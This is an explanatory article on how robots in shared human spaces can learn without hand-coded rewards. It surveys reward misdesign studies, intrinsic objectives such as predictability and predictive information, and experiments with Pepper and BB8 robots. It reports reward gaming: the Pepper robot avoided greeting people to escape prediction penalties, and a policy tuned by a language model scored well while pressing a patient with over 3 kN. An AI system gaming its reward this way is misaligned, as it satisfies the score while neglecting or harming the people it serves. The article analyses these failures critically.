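# How robots can learn from people in shared spaces without hand-coded rewards

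## What is a hand-coded reward, and why is it hard to write one for a robot near people?

Robots increasingly work in places that people also use, such as hospital corridors, kitchens, pavements and shop floors. Nobody can program every movement for such places in advance, so researchers let robots learn, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, a rule called a reward function scores each result, and the robot gradually changes its behaviour to get higher scores. A hand-coded reward is a reward function that an engineer writes for one task, choosing which things count and how much weight each gets.

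It is hard to write a good reward by hand for a robot near people. It matters whether the robot crowds someone, startles them or makes them wait, but there is no agreed way to weigh these against the robot's speed. To get around this problem, some researchers propose intrinsic objectives, which are general-purpose scores that a robot can compute from its own experience without a description of the task. Others get the score from people, either by asking them or by watching how they react.

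### How reinforcement learning works

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent, which is the part of the robot that learns, observes a state. For a robot in a corridor, the state might be its own position and speed and the positions of the people around it. The agent then takes an action, such as turning or slowing down. The environment moves to a new state, and a component that Barto calls the critic sends back a number, the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and the agent learns by changing the policy.

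The agent tries to maximise the total reward over the future, so a costly action now can be the right one if it leads to more later. Usually the total is a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent's aim as finding the policy with the highest expected value of this sum. The discount factor sets how quickly rewards lose value with delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and four decisions a second, a reward of 1 on arrival is worth 0.67 at the start if the trip takes 10 seconds and 0.53 if it takes 16.

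Rewards also differ in how often they give the robot useful feedback. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, for example 1 when the robot reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. One robot that learned to greet people had a direct reward of this kind. A sparse reward is easy to write and close to what the engineer wants, but an untrained robot may move around for a very long time before it first reaches the goal, and all of its failures until then score the same. A dense reward gives feedback at nearly every step. Yu and colleagues describe the usual way to convert a sparse reward into a dense one, which is to replace the yes-or-no signal with the remaining distance to the goal. The robot then learns faster, but the engineer has specified something about how to do the task as well as what the task is, and this causes much of the difficulty with hand-coded rewards.

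### One weight in a corridor

Suppose a robot meets a person in a corridor. It can squeeze past at once, leaving 0.4 m between them, and reach the far end in 10 seconds. Or it can wait for the person to come by, pass at 1.2 m, and arrive after 16 seconds. An engineer who wants the robot to be both quick and considerate might write:

$$\text{reward} = -\,\text{time} - w \times \max(0,\ 1\,\text{m} - \text{distance})$$

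Time is in seconds and distance is the closest approach in metres. Any gap wider than a metre adds no penalty. The weight $w$ sets how many seconds of the robot's time count the same as one metre of intrusion.

Squeezing past intrudes by 0.6 m, so it scores $-10 - 0.6w$. Waiting scores $-16$ whatever the weight $w$. The two scores are equal at $w = 10$, so the robot squeezes past at $w = 9$, where doing so scores $-15.4$, but waits at $w = 11$, where squeezing past would score $-16.6$.

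The task "get to the end of the corridor" doesn't determine whether $w$ should be 9 or 11, since the robot gets there with either value. The task also gives no reason to set the comfortable gap at one metre, increase the penalty in a straight line, or count only the closest moment. The right value of $w$ presumably also depends on who is coming the other way, since a patient with a walking frame and a porter who passes the same robot forty times a day may want different things.

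Published rewards for robots among pedestrians use similar terms. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists the usual ones: a penalty for collisions, a reward for arrival, a penalty for coming closer to a person than a set distance, and in some work a small reward per step towards the goal or a penalty for breaking a social norm. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives a full set of values. The robot receives 1 for arriving and loses 0.05 for hitting an obstacle or 0.5 for hitting a person. The discomfort zone extends 0.2 m from the robot's edge, and for each quarter-second step that a person is inside it, the robot loses an eighth of the depth of intrusion in metres.

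Under those values, the robot in the corridor receives no penalty for passing at 0.4 m. Even if it spent a second 0.1 m from the person, it would lose only 0.05. If the discount factor were 0.99 per step, waiting six seconds would lower the value of arrival by 0.14, nearly three times as much. Together, four or five numbers that each look harmless make brushing past people score higher than waiting, although nobody wrote that preference into the reward.

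Researchers openly describe tuning these numbers. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses a comfort term much like the one above, multiplied by a factor that grows with the robot's speed, and describes its coefficients as tunable to trade efficiency against social compliance. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) calls the weight on personal space a "knob" between the same two goals. *EmoBipedNav* (2025), which uses a walking robot, sets the discomfort distance at 0.2 m for a happy pedestrian, 0.35 m for a neutral one and 0.5 m for one in a bad mood. Its reward terms affected one another so strongly that the researchers could not identify the best combination. They adjusted the terms by hand and settled for a combination they call feasible and suboptimal.

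Tuning a weight by hand is tolerable if someone can measure what the weight controls, but comfort is hard to measure too. In the one-on-one trials of *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), volunteers walked near a mobile robot and rated their comfort, and most measurable features of the motion correlated only moderately with their ratings. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports that minimum distance, the main measure of discomfort in most research, is insufficient by itself and that the smoothness of the motion also matters. In one set of its trials, the robot's speed made walkers uncomfortable while their overall comfort ratings stayed fairly high. So $w$ in the corridor may be a weight on the wrong quantity, in which case tuning it would not fix the problem.

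### What happens when experts write rewards

Self-driving cars have the longest record of hand-coded rewards for machines near people. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies a set of simple checks to that record, drawing on 19 publications and examining ten of them closely. One check compares two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone with a stake would prefer that the car stayed parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total reward.

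The two that passed did badly on a harder check. Knox and colleagues mixed successful trips with crashes and worked out how often a car could crash before its average score fell to that of a parked car. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest broke even at about 2,000 times that driver's crash rate. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

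The same calculation applies to the pedestrian reward above, which gives 1 for arrival and subtracts 0.5 for hitting a person. If a collision ends the run, and we ignore the smaller terms and discounting, a robot that hits someone on two runs out of three and arrives on the third scores the same as one that stays put. A robot trained on this reward would not necessarily hit anybody, since avoiding people still scores better than hitting them. But the 0.5 penalty plainly does not reflect how bad its designers think a collision is.

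Competent people write such rewards partly because they use shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually goes with success, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this, and some of these additions can easily work against their purpose. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Another reason is the number of things to weigh. Their list for driving includes progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and residents. A reward that leaves one of these out gives it no weight. Bystanders, the people in the shared space whom the robot is not there to serve, are easy to leave out.

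Designing rewards by trial and error causes further problems. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written down a weighted sum, trained a car, looked at what it did and changed the weights until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues later surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design rewards for an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

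Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant ranked the situations from best to worst as being fed and watered (1), only hungry (0.3), only thirsty (−0.35), and both hungry and thirsty (−1). The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, and never eat. Like this participant, most (83%) set the numbers by judging how good each situation was by itself, but the learning algorithm adds them up over time. A designer could easily make the same mistake when setting a comfort penalty for every step a robot spends near a person.

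Trial and error also fits the reward to the particular learning algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did markedly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. When Booth and colleagues scored 5,196 reward functions under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). They acknowledge that all of this comes from one toy task. But the task has a known correct answer, which robots near people do not have, so it does not seem an unfairly difficult test.

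### Making the designer's job easier

Some researchers have tried to help the designer instead. The best-known study with a robot near a person is by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Normally an engineer looks for one set of weights that works in every test scene, and a change that repairs one scene breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let people tune each scene separately and had an algorithm combine the answers. It treats each set of weights as a clue to the true reward, on the assumption that a designer is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in that scene:

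$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R(\xi_{\tilde\theta};\, \theta^*)\big)$$

A designer is more likely to pick weights $\tilde\theta$ for scene $M$ when the path $\xi$ that those weights produce earns a higher reward $R$ under the true weights $\theta^*$. The constant $\beta$ stands for the designer's skill. Combining the designer's choices from all the scenes gives a probability distribution over the true weights, and the robot plans with the average of that distribution.

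In their arm study, 60 people recruited online adjusted four sliders until the path of a simulated seven-jointed arm in a household scene came close to a target path on the screen. The sliders set the weights on the distances from the arm's end to a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Separate tuning took significantly less time than joint tuning, and its weights lost less of the true reward in new scenes. Averaged over this study and an earlier one with 30 people in a grid world, separate tuning reduced time by 51.4% and the loss by 69.8%, and raised ratings of ease by 84.6%.

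These effects are large, but the method helped most when each scene contained only some of the features that mattered. When every scene contained all of them, it did about as well as ordinary tuning. The corridor is therefore a poor fit for the method, since time and distance matter in every encounter. More importantly, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the right path, which they list as a limitation, so somebody had already decided how near to a person's head the arm should pass. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for the driving behaviour they preferred. There was no true reward to compare these with, so the researchers counted collisions, departures from the track and other obvious faults instead.

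A second kind of help is a score for the reward function. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) score a reward function from −1 to 1 by how often its totals rank pairs of behaviours the same way a person did. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a simulated moon lander to match an expert's preferences. Rewards from the six who saw the score produced landings on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the five who did not, though the sample was small and the error margins were wide. Those with the score still changed the weights 44 times on average, against 50 without it. An expert again had to say beforehand which behaviour was better.

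Other researchers hand the tuning to language models, which write the reward as program code and revise it based on how the trained robot behaves. These rewards typically outscore human-written ones, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that compares six such methods in simulation. Two of its authors also watched clips of the trained robots and judged whether they had done the task. Their judgements correlated closely with the benchmark score for an arm that pressed buttons and opened drawers (0.78), but only weakly for robots that assisted a patient (0.36). One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own hand-designed reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm, at one point, with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

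Two raters are very few, but a large sample isn't needed to recognize 3 kilonewtons as a problem. The force was hard to see on video, and the score did not rule it out. A language model searches for weights much faster than a person can, so if the score omits something that matters to the patient, the model will also find weights that exploit the omission faster.

### Objectives that do not name the task

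In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek classify rewards by purpose. A problem-specific reward function, such as one for playing backgammon or dispatching lifts, gives extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward function is problem-independent, and its designer intends it to help with a wide class of problems.

Their example is a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey that cries out if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing. The agent earned intrinsic reward in proportion to its error in predicting events such as the light coming on. It therefore repeated a surprising event until it could cause and predict it. The reward then faded, and the agent moved on to something else. Learning to turn on lights and music gave it the skills it needed to make the monkey cry out,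 though the intrinsic reward had no term for the monkey.

An engineer still wrote that reward, and an engineer decided that changes in light and sound were the events worth predicting. Intrinsic objectives move human choices to a more general level. They do not abolish them. The weight problem can also come back by another door. Barto and Şimşek warn that an agent may pursue its intrinsic reward at the expense of its task, and the common way of using both, as Yu and colleagues describe it, is a weighted sum:

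$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{int}} + (1 - \lambda)\, r_{\text{ext}}$$

The engineer must choose $\lambda$, which is as arbitrary as $w$ in the corridor. The more ambitious proposals for robots near people drop the extrinsic part. That asks much more of the idea than the playroom did, because the general score then has to stand in for the task's reward, where before it only helped the agent explore. (A rival approach trains one general-purpose reward model on examples from many tasks.)

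Here an intrinsic objective always means a score that its designers define without reference to a particular task. The word "intrinsic" has two other uses, both of which describe where a signal comes from. In work on brain-computer interfaces, it can mean feedback that arises inside a person's brain, such as the error-related potential, a response that scalp electrodes pick up after the person notices a mistake. Roboticists sometimes use it for a reward that the robot's own perception system computes, for example when a camera and a neural network recognise that a door is open. As Barto and Şimşek point out, if the critic sits inside the organism, then all reward is intrinsic, and the word no longer separates one kind of reward from another. A reward for open doors is specific to doors wherever it is computed, so it is not intrinsic in the sense used here.

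### Entropy and mutual information

Several of these objectives use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and its unit is the bit. If a person who meets the robot steps left or right with equal probability, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If the person steps left nine times in ten, it drops to 0.47 bits. If the person always steps left, it is zero.

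Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Write $X$ for the side the robot takes and $Y$ for the side the person takes. Then

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the person that remains once the robot's side is known. Suppose the robot takes each side half the time:

| What the person does | Uncertainty about the person, $H(Y)$ | What remains once the robot's side is known, $H(Y \mid X)$ | Mutual information |
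|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the opposite side to the robot | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Takes the opposite side nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Picks a side at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always steps left | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The person in the last row is perfectly predictable, and the robot has no influence on them. An objective that rewards low uncertainty would give this encounter the maximum score, while one that rewards mutual information would give it zero. Neither quantity measures whether the person stepped aside politely or jumped.

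Researchers have proposed four intrinsic objectives for robots near people. One rewards a robot when people respond to it in ways that it can predict. Another penalises it for counterfactual perturbation, the difference between what people do when the robot acts and what they would have done if it had not intruded. A third rewards it for increasing a person's empowerment, a measure of their control over the future, defined as the maximum mutual information between their actions and the states that follow. The fourth rewards it for interpreting a user's commands so that they carry as much information as possible about what happens next.

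Human feedback can supplement or replace these objectives. Deliberate feedback includes ratings, comparisons, pushes on the robot's arm, and takeovers of the controls. Implicit feedback, such as a facial expression or a brain signal, comes from someone who is not trying to teach the robot.

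## Can a robot learn social behaviour by seeking predictable responses?

People who offer a hand usually have a good idea whether the other person will take it. Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, built a robot's reward on that observation. The robot earned reward when it correctly predicted how people would respond to its next action. They assumed that human behaviour is predictable, so a robot that picks actions whose results it can foresee should mostly pick suitable ones. (Navigation researchers use prediction differently, to forecast where pedestrians will walk so that the robot can keep out of their way.)

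They also had a practical reason for using predictions, which the robot can check at every step. Their earlier robot had learned from a reward for successful handshakes, and handshakes are rare.

### How the greeting robot worked

The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid with cameras in its head and a touch sensor under a glove on its right hand. It stood in places such as a cafeteria and a department reception and chose among four actions:

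- **Wait:** turn the head in a random direction.
- **Look:** find a person and follow them with the head.
- **Wave:** look at people, wave and say hello.
- **Handshake:** hold out the right arm for three seconds and, if something touches the hand, grip it and say "nice to meet you".

After each action, a program checked the touch sensor for a handshake and used image-recognition software to check the last eight camera frames for anyone looking at the robot or smiling.

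The robot used two neural networks. The prediction network took in eight recent images and the action the robot was about to perform, and gave a probability for each event. It learned by minimising its average error over the three events:

$$L = -\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[e_j \log \hat e_j + (1-e_j)\log(1-\hat e_j)\big]$$

Here $e_j$ is 1 if event $j$ happened and 0 if it did not, and $\hat e_j$ is the predicted probability of that event. The error is small when the network gave a high probability to what happened.

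The second network, called a Q-network, chose the action. It estimated the discounted return that would follow from each of the four actions, and the robot took the action with the highest estimate. Training moved each estimate $Q(s,a)$, for action $a$ in state $s$, towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. The discount factor was 0.9. The reward $r$ came from rounding the predicted probabilities and comparing them with the events:

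| Events predicted correctly | Reward |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| One or two | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

Suppose a woman stops in front of the robot and it is about to offer its hand. The prediction network predicts a handshake, eye contact and a smile. If she does all three, the Q-network receives 1. If she shakes hands and looks at the robot but doesn't smile, it receives 0. If she walks off without looking at the robot, it receives −0.1, but it would have received 1 if the prediction network had predicted that. The table rewards correct predictions, whether or not the response was friendly.

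### What the robot learned

Qureshi and colleagues trained the robot with this reward on 13,938 interactions from their earlier study. In that study, a Pepper robot had spent 14 days in public places, about four hours a day, learning from the direct reward: 1 for a successful handshake, −0.1 for a failed one and 0 for any other action. The earlier robot began by acting at random and was supposed to do so less and less over 28,000 steps. It completed only half of them because internet speeds varied, so more than half of its choices were still random at the end.

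To compare the two rewards, the researchers collected 560 new situations with a robot acting at random. Three volunteers viewed the eight frames from each situation and judged whether a person would have chosen the same action as the trained network. If most of them disagreed with the network, the volunteers picked a better action. The results below are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine how often a policy's chosen action was right with how often it chose an action when that action was right. The researchers also ran each policy in a public place for one day, taking 600 steps over about two hours at lunchtime, and recorded the share of offered handshakes that people accepted.

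| Policy | F1 score | Share of handshakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct predictions | 0.968 | 0.514 |
| Rewarded for handshakes | 0.949 | 0.481 |
| Random | 0.238 | 0.170 |

Both trained policies did far better than random. In the researchers' examples, the robot rewarded for correct predictions waited when people were talking to each other or walking away, waved at people in the distance, and offered its hand to those who stood in front of it and looked at it. It seems fair to call this social behaviour, although nobody had rewarded it directly.

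The evidence that the prediction-trained policy beat the handshake-trained one is weak. The difference in F1 comes to about 11 of the 560 situations, and only three people judged them. The judges also saw the robot's choice before giving their own opinion. Where either a look or a wave would do, they would probably accept whichever one they saw, so the two policies may have been scored against different answers. The difference of 0.033 in the handshake results would be only slightly larger than its standard error even if the robot had offered a handshake at every step on both days, and it offered fewer. The random policy ran on the first day, the prediction-trained policy on the second and the handshake-trained policy on the third, by which time people who regularly ate there may have tired of the robot.

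The results for single actions are mixed. When the judges thought the robot should wait, the handshake-trained policy always waited, but the prediction-trained policy did something else 14% of the time, which is a drawback of the new reward if the person would rather be left alone. However, the handshake-trained policy offered its hand in 8.7% of the situations that called for something else, compared with 4.5% for the prediction-trained policy, and failed to wave in 31% of the situations that called for a wave, compared with 4%.

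A less prominent result supports the new reward better. The researchers separately trained one part of the Q-network on greyscale images and another on depth images, then averaged their outputs. Each part by itself scored above 0.91 with the prediction reward, compared with 0.691 and 0.682 with the handshake reward. The handshake reward is zero for three of the four actions, so a network learns little from most of its experience. A reward that gives feedback after every action plausibly makes better use of the same 14 days.

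The robot's scores in public are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of its prediction network. On the 560 random situations, the network predicted all three events correctly 88.9% of the time. At that rate, a random policy should earn more than 500 points in 600 steps, but it earned 17 on its day in public, and the trained policy earned 66. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the low totals to people who stopped responding to the robot, but under their own table, the robot gets full points for correctly predicting that it will be ignored. Either the predictions were much worse on those days or the count left something out, so the rise from 17 to 66 is not strong evidence that the robot learned to make people more predictable.

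### Why heavy penalties made the robot wait

Qureshi and colleagues also varied the penalty for getting all three events wrong, using values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. A penalty of 0.1 produced the behaviour the judges found most acceptable. With high penalties, the robot waited almost all the time, occasionally looked at someone, and rarely waved or offered its hand. The researchers describe this as hacking the reward. A wave or a handshake can change what people are doing, which makes what happens next harder to predict, so a robot can avoid mistakes by leaving people alone.

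Some invented odds show how this happens. Say that the robot faces someone who might or might not shake hands. If it offers its hand, its predictions are all right with probability 0.6 and all wrong with probability 0.3. If it waits, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05. In the remaining cases it gets some events right and earns nothing. With a penalty of $p$, the expected rewards for one step are

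$$\text{handshake} = 0.6 - 0.3p, \qquad \text{wait} = 0.5 - 0.05p$$

| Penalty | Handshake | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.495 | Handshake |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Wait |

The two are equal at $p = 0.4$. The person is the same in every row of the table. The penalty determines whether the robot greets them, much as the weight $w$ determined whether the robot in the corridor squeezed past. The aim of predicting people correctly does not specify what the penalty should be.

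The judges found two variants of the reward less acceptable than the version that gave zero for getting one or two events right. One variant gave 0.8 or 0.9 for one or two right, and the other gave −0.1 for anything short of all three.

Waiting is sometimes the right thing for a robot to do. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) used an experiment with 32 volunteers to compare a robot that engaged people continuously with one that took account of the context, and concluded that more interaction does not mean better engagement. Holding back is considerate when someone is busy, but the Pepper that was heavily penalised for mistakes held back to avoid them, and would presumably have done so even with somebody who had walked over to say hello.

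The waiting problem might also have been worse if the robot had learned from scratch in public, which the experiment did not test. The recorded interactions included many handshakes because the earlier robot had tried them at random or to earn its direct reward. A robot that sought predictable responses from the start might have settled on waiting before it had learned when people accept a handshake.

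### What the designers still chose

Predictability is a general idea, but the designers had to make many choices before the robot could use it, including which events it would register. They chose handshakes, smiles and eye contact, which are all signs of welcome, but did not include flinches, frowns or steps backwards. If someone backed away from the outstretched hand, the robot would register only that no handshake had taken place.

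They also chose the robot's four actions, all of them polite, which may explain much of its good behaviour. Blocking a doorway also has a very predictable effect on people, but the Pepper stayed in one place and had no such action.

The researchers then relied directly on human judgement to choose the reward values. They tried at least seven versions of the prediction reward, evaluated them with the volunteers' procedure, and reported their main results for the version that did best. They describe no similar search for the handshake reward, so the comparison of 0.968 with 0.949 is between the best of several versions and what seems to be a single attempt.

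Whether this reward counts as intrinsic depends on the definition. Rewarding correct predictions does not refer to a task, but the events the robot has to predict come from the task of greeting people. *Human perception of intrinsically motivated autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition by Oudeyer and Kaplan, under which a measure is not intrinsic if it depends on what the sensor readings mean. The Pepper's reward does not meet this definition because it needs a smile detector.

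The robot also had no memory of its last action. If a person shook its hand and stayed where they were, it offered its hand again, and people stopped responding after a few seconds. Qureshi and colleagues propose giving it a memory and more actions. That would probably help, but the reward doesn't favour variety, and the response to a repeated greeting can become very predictable once everyone ignores it.

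### Rewarding surprise or progress

Curiosity rewards use prediction differently. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) connects curiosity with situations that are surprising, new, of intermediate complexity or marked by prediction errors. A robot receives a surprise reward when its prediction is wrong and a learning-progress reward when its predictions are improving.

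A hypothetical robot waves at two people. Anna always waves back, while Ben waves back half the time, at random. At first the robot guesses whether each person will wave back, so it is wrong about both of them half the time. After a while it is never wrong about Anna but still wrong about Ben half the time.

| Reward | Anna, at first | Anna, once learned | Ben, always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability (minus the error) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
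| Surprise (the error) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learning progress (the fall in error) | Positive | 0 | 0 |

A robot that seeks predictability will keep waving at Anna, while one that seeks surprise will pester Ben for as long as he remains unpredictable. A robot that seeks learning progress will practise on Anna until it can predict her responses, and then it has no reason to bother either of them. This robot therefore seems the most tolerable of the three, at least in theory, although each new acquaintance would give it something else to learn.

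People also like novelty, within limits. Oudeyer and colleagues cite experiments in which infants preferred to look at things of intermediate complexity, and describe a long-standing idea in psychology that people look for situations between complete certainty and complete uncertainty. This may partly explain why people gave up on the Pepper's repeated handshakes. But the same review describes an equally large body of experiments in which animals and people avoid what is new. One proposed explanation is that they learn from experience which kinds of novelty turn out badly. A robot that constantly does new things may interest some people and drive others away.

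Research on curiosity has focused on how it affects the robot's own learning, sometimes with guidance from a human teacher. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot that was curious about all its senses, including the voice feedback it received, reached a generalisation score of 85.1% after 60,000 rounds of training. Without curiosity, it reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds. Halving the training time would be valuable for a robot that has to practise around people, but these scores do not measure how people would feel about a robot practising on them.

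### Predictive information

Another intrinsic objective rewards variety and predictability together. Predictive information is the mutual information between a robot's past and future sensor readings:

$$I = H(S_{\text{future}}) - H(S_{\text{future}} \mid S_{\text{past}})$$

The first term is large when the robot experiences many different things, and the second is small when the robot can predict what comes next from the past. Suppose a sensor has four possible readings. If the robot sits still, the reading never changes and predictive information is zero. If something shakes the robot at random, the future has 2 bits of entropy, but predictive information is still zero because the past doesn't help predict the next reading. If the robot moves so that the sensor cycles through all four readings in a fixed order, predictive information is the full 2 bits. The Pepper's strategy of doing nothing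 would therefore score zero here.

Computing this exactly on a real robot is impractical. Scheunemann and colleagues use an approximation by Martius, Der and Ay that looks back only two time steps. One small neural network turns sensor readings into movement and another predicts the next readings. If the prediction errors are small and follow a bell curve, predictive information becomes

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma| - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|D|$$

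where $\Sigma$ measures how far the readings spread from their predicted course over two steps and $D$ measures the noise in a single step. The method treats the noise as something that the robot's behaviour cannot affect, and therefore drops the second term. Every update then makes $\Sigma$ larger, which in practice amplifies small fluctuations in the robot's own movement.

The assumption about noise is questionable around people. A robot that bumps into someone's hand may get shoved in return, and that disturbance depends heavily on what the robot did. Scheunemann and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions no longer strictly hold once people interact with the robot, but argue that its behaviour remains varied.

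The robot in their experiments also can't recognise people. Its sensors measure only its own motion, so it can't tell a nudge from a collision with a wall. Qureshi and colleagues rewarded their robot for predicting people, while this one tries to make its own sensations rich and predictable, and people affect those sensations by bumping it. The experiments with it therefore tested how such a robot comes across to the people who handle it.

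### How people saw the robot

Scheunemann had earlier worked with autistic children and a ball-shaped robot, adjusting its behaviour separately for each of 20 children to keep it predictable enough to be comfortable and varied enough to be interesting. He hoped an intrinsic objective could make these adjustments unnecessary.

The first study, *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn, 2019), used a BB8, a 168-gram toy version of the rolling robot from the Star Wars films. Sixteen people, mostly university staff and students with a background in computer science, spent about ten minutes with each of two versions of the robot. The adaptive version kept updating its networks to increase predictive information. The reactive version started with the same networks, already trained to increase predictive information, but never changed them.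 The robot rolled around on a table with a hill, a pit and one open edge, and participants had to stop it from falling off.

None of the eight questionnaire scales showed a statistically significant difference. The researchers had set the adaptive robot to change quickly so that it could escape the pit within 20 seconds. Participants were not impressed by the escapes, and the fast changes made the robot too unpredictable. Some preferred the reactive version because its pattern was stable and it seemed easier to keep on the table.

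The researchers still called one result promising. Participants tended to rate the adaptive robot higher on warmth, a scale that includes words such as "happy", "social" and "compassionate". The effect size $r$ was 0.32, where 0.3 counts as medium and 0.5 as large, but with a p-value of 0.366 it could easily be chance. The adaptive robot also tended to score higher on discomfort, with a larger effect (0.52) and a lower p-value (0.141). The evidence of a drawback is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence of a benefit.

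The 2022 article describes a second, better-designed study with 24 people. The round table had a wall around its edge so the robot could not fall off. Participants used a wand to nudge or block the robot. The researchers gave it no apparent goal and asked people to find out whether its two versions behaved differently, because people who think a robot has a task will judge how well it does that task. Each version ran for about five minutes.

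This time the adaptive robot scored significantly higher on warmth, by a median of 0.83 points on a seven-point scale ($r = 0.555$, $p = 0.007$), as the researchers had predicted. People also liked it more and found it more lifelike. The two versions did not differ significantly in competence ($p = 0.988$) or perceived intelligence ($p = 0.715$), so the higher warmth was probably not a side effect of seeming cleverer. People again reported slightly more discomfort with the adaptive robot, but the difference was not significant.

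The comparison was confounded, however, because the two robots also moved differently. The adaptive robot controlled its two wheels directly, so it could reverse and wobble. The reactive robot used the toy's built-in balancing system, which kept it mostly upright and moving forwards. People may have liked the wobble. Scheunemann and colleagues write that the two versions are hard to tell apart by eye. But in his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), Scheunemann reports that participants in this study gave a median rating of 5 out of 5 for how different the two were. He concludes that a fair test needed a more similar baseline.

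His solution was ingenious. The new baseline would use the same wheels, sensors and starting networks, and would replay the network updates recorded in an earlier session. Its behaviour would keep changing, but the changes would have nothing to do with the person in front of it. In the third study, according to his summary, participants found the baseline almost indistinguishable from the adaptive robot and about equally animated, yet still rated the adaptive robot significantly warmer. If that holds up, it is the best evidence in the series that the objective itself matters, since the wobble can no longer explain the difference. (The same summary claims a significant effect on warmth in all three studies, which is wrong for the first one. Elsewhere in the thesis he acknowledges that its effects were not significant.)

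Scheunemann also found that people preferred to continue with the robot they rated warmest. He and his colleagues leave open whether the effect lasts and whether it appears with other kinds of robot. People may warm more easily to a toy that weighs less than an apple than to a hospital robot that amplifies its own small fluctuations. Predictive information also doesn't reward a robot for carrying out a useful task. Scheunemann and his colleagues suggest using it to generate movement when the robot has nothing else to do, or combining it with scripted behaviour or an ordinary task reward, which would require someone to decide how much each part should count.

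## Can a robot learn to stay out of people's way by minimising its effect on them?

Most of the people a robot passes in a building have no business with it and would presumably like to carry on with what they were doing. Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, built a training objective for an office robot on that idea. The objective penalises counterfactual perturbation, the change that the robot's intrusion makes to what a person does. A greeting robot has to get a reaction out of somebody, but this robot does best when nobody reacts to it at all. (SACSoN stands for Scalable Autonomous Control for Social Navigation.)

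### Predicting the same walk twice

It is impossible to observe how the same person, at the same moment, would respond to both a moving robot and a stopped one. Hirose and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict a pedestrian's path over the next eight time steps from the person's recent path, the robot's recent path and the robot's planned path.

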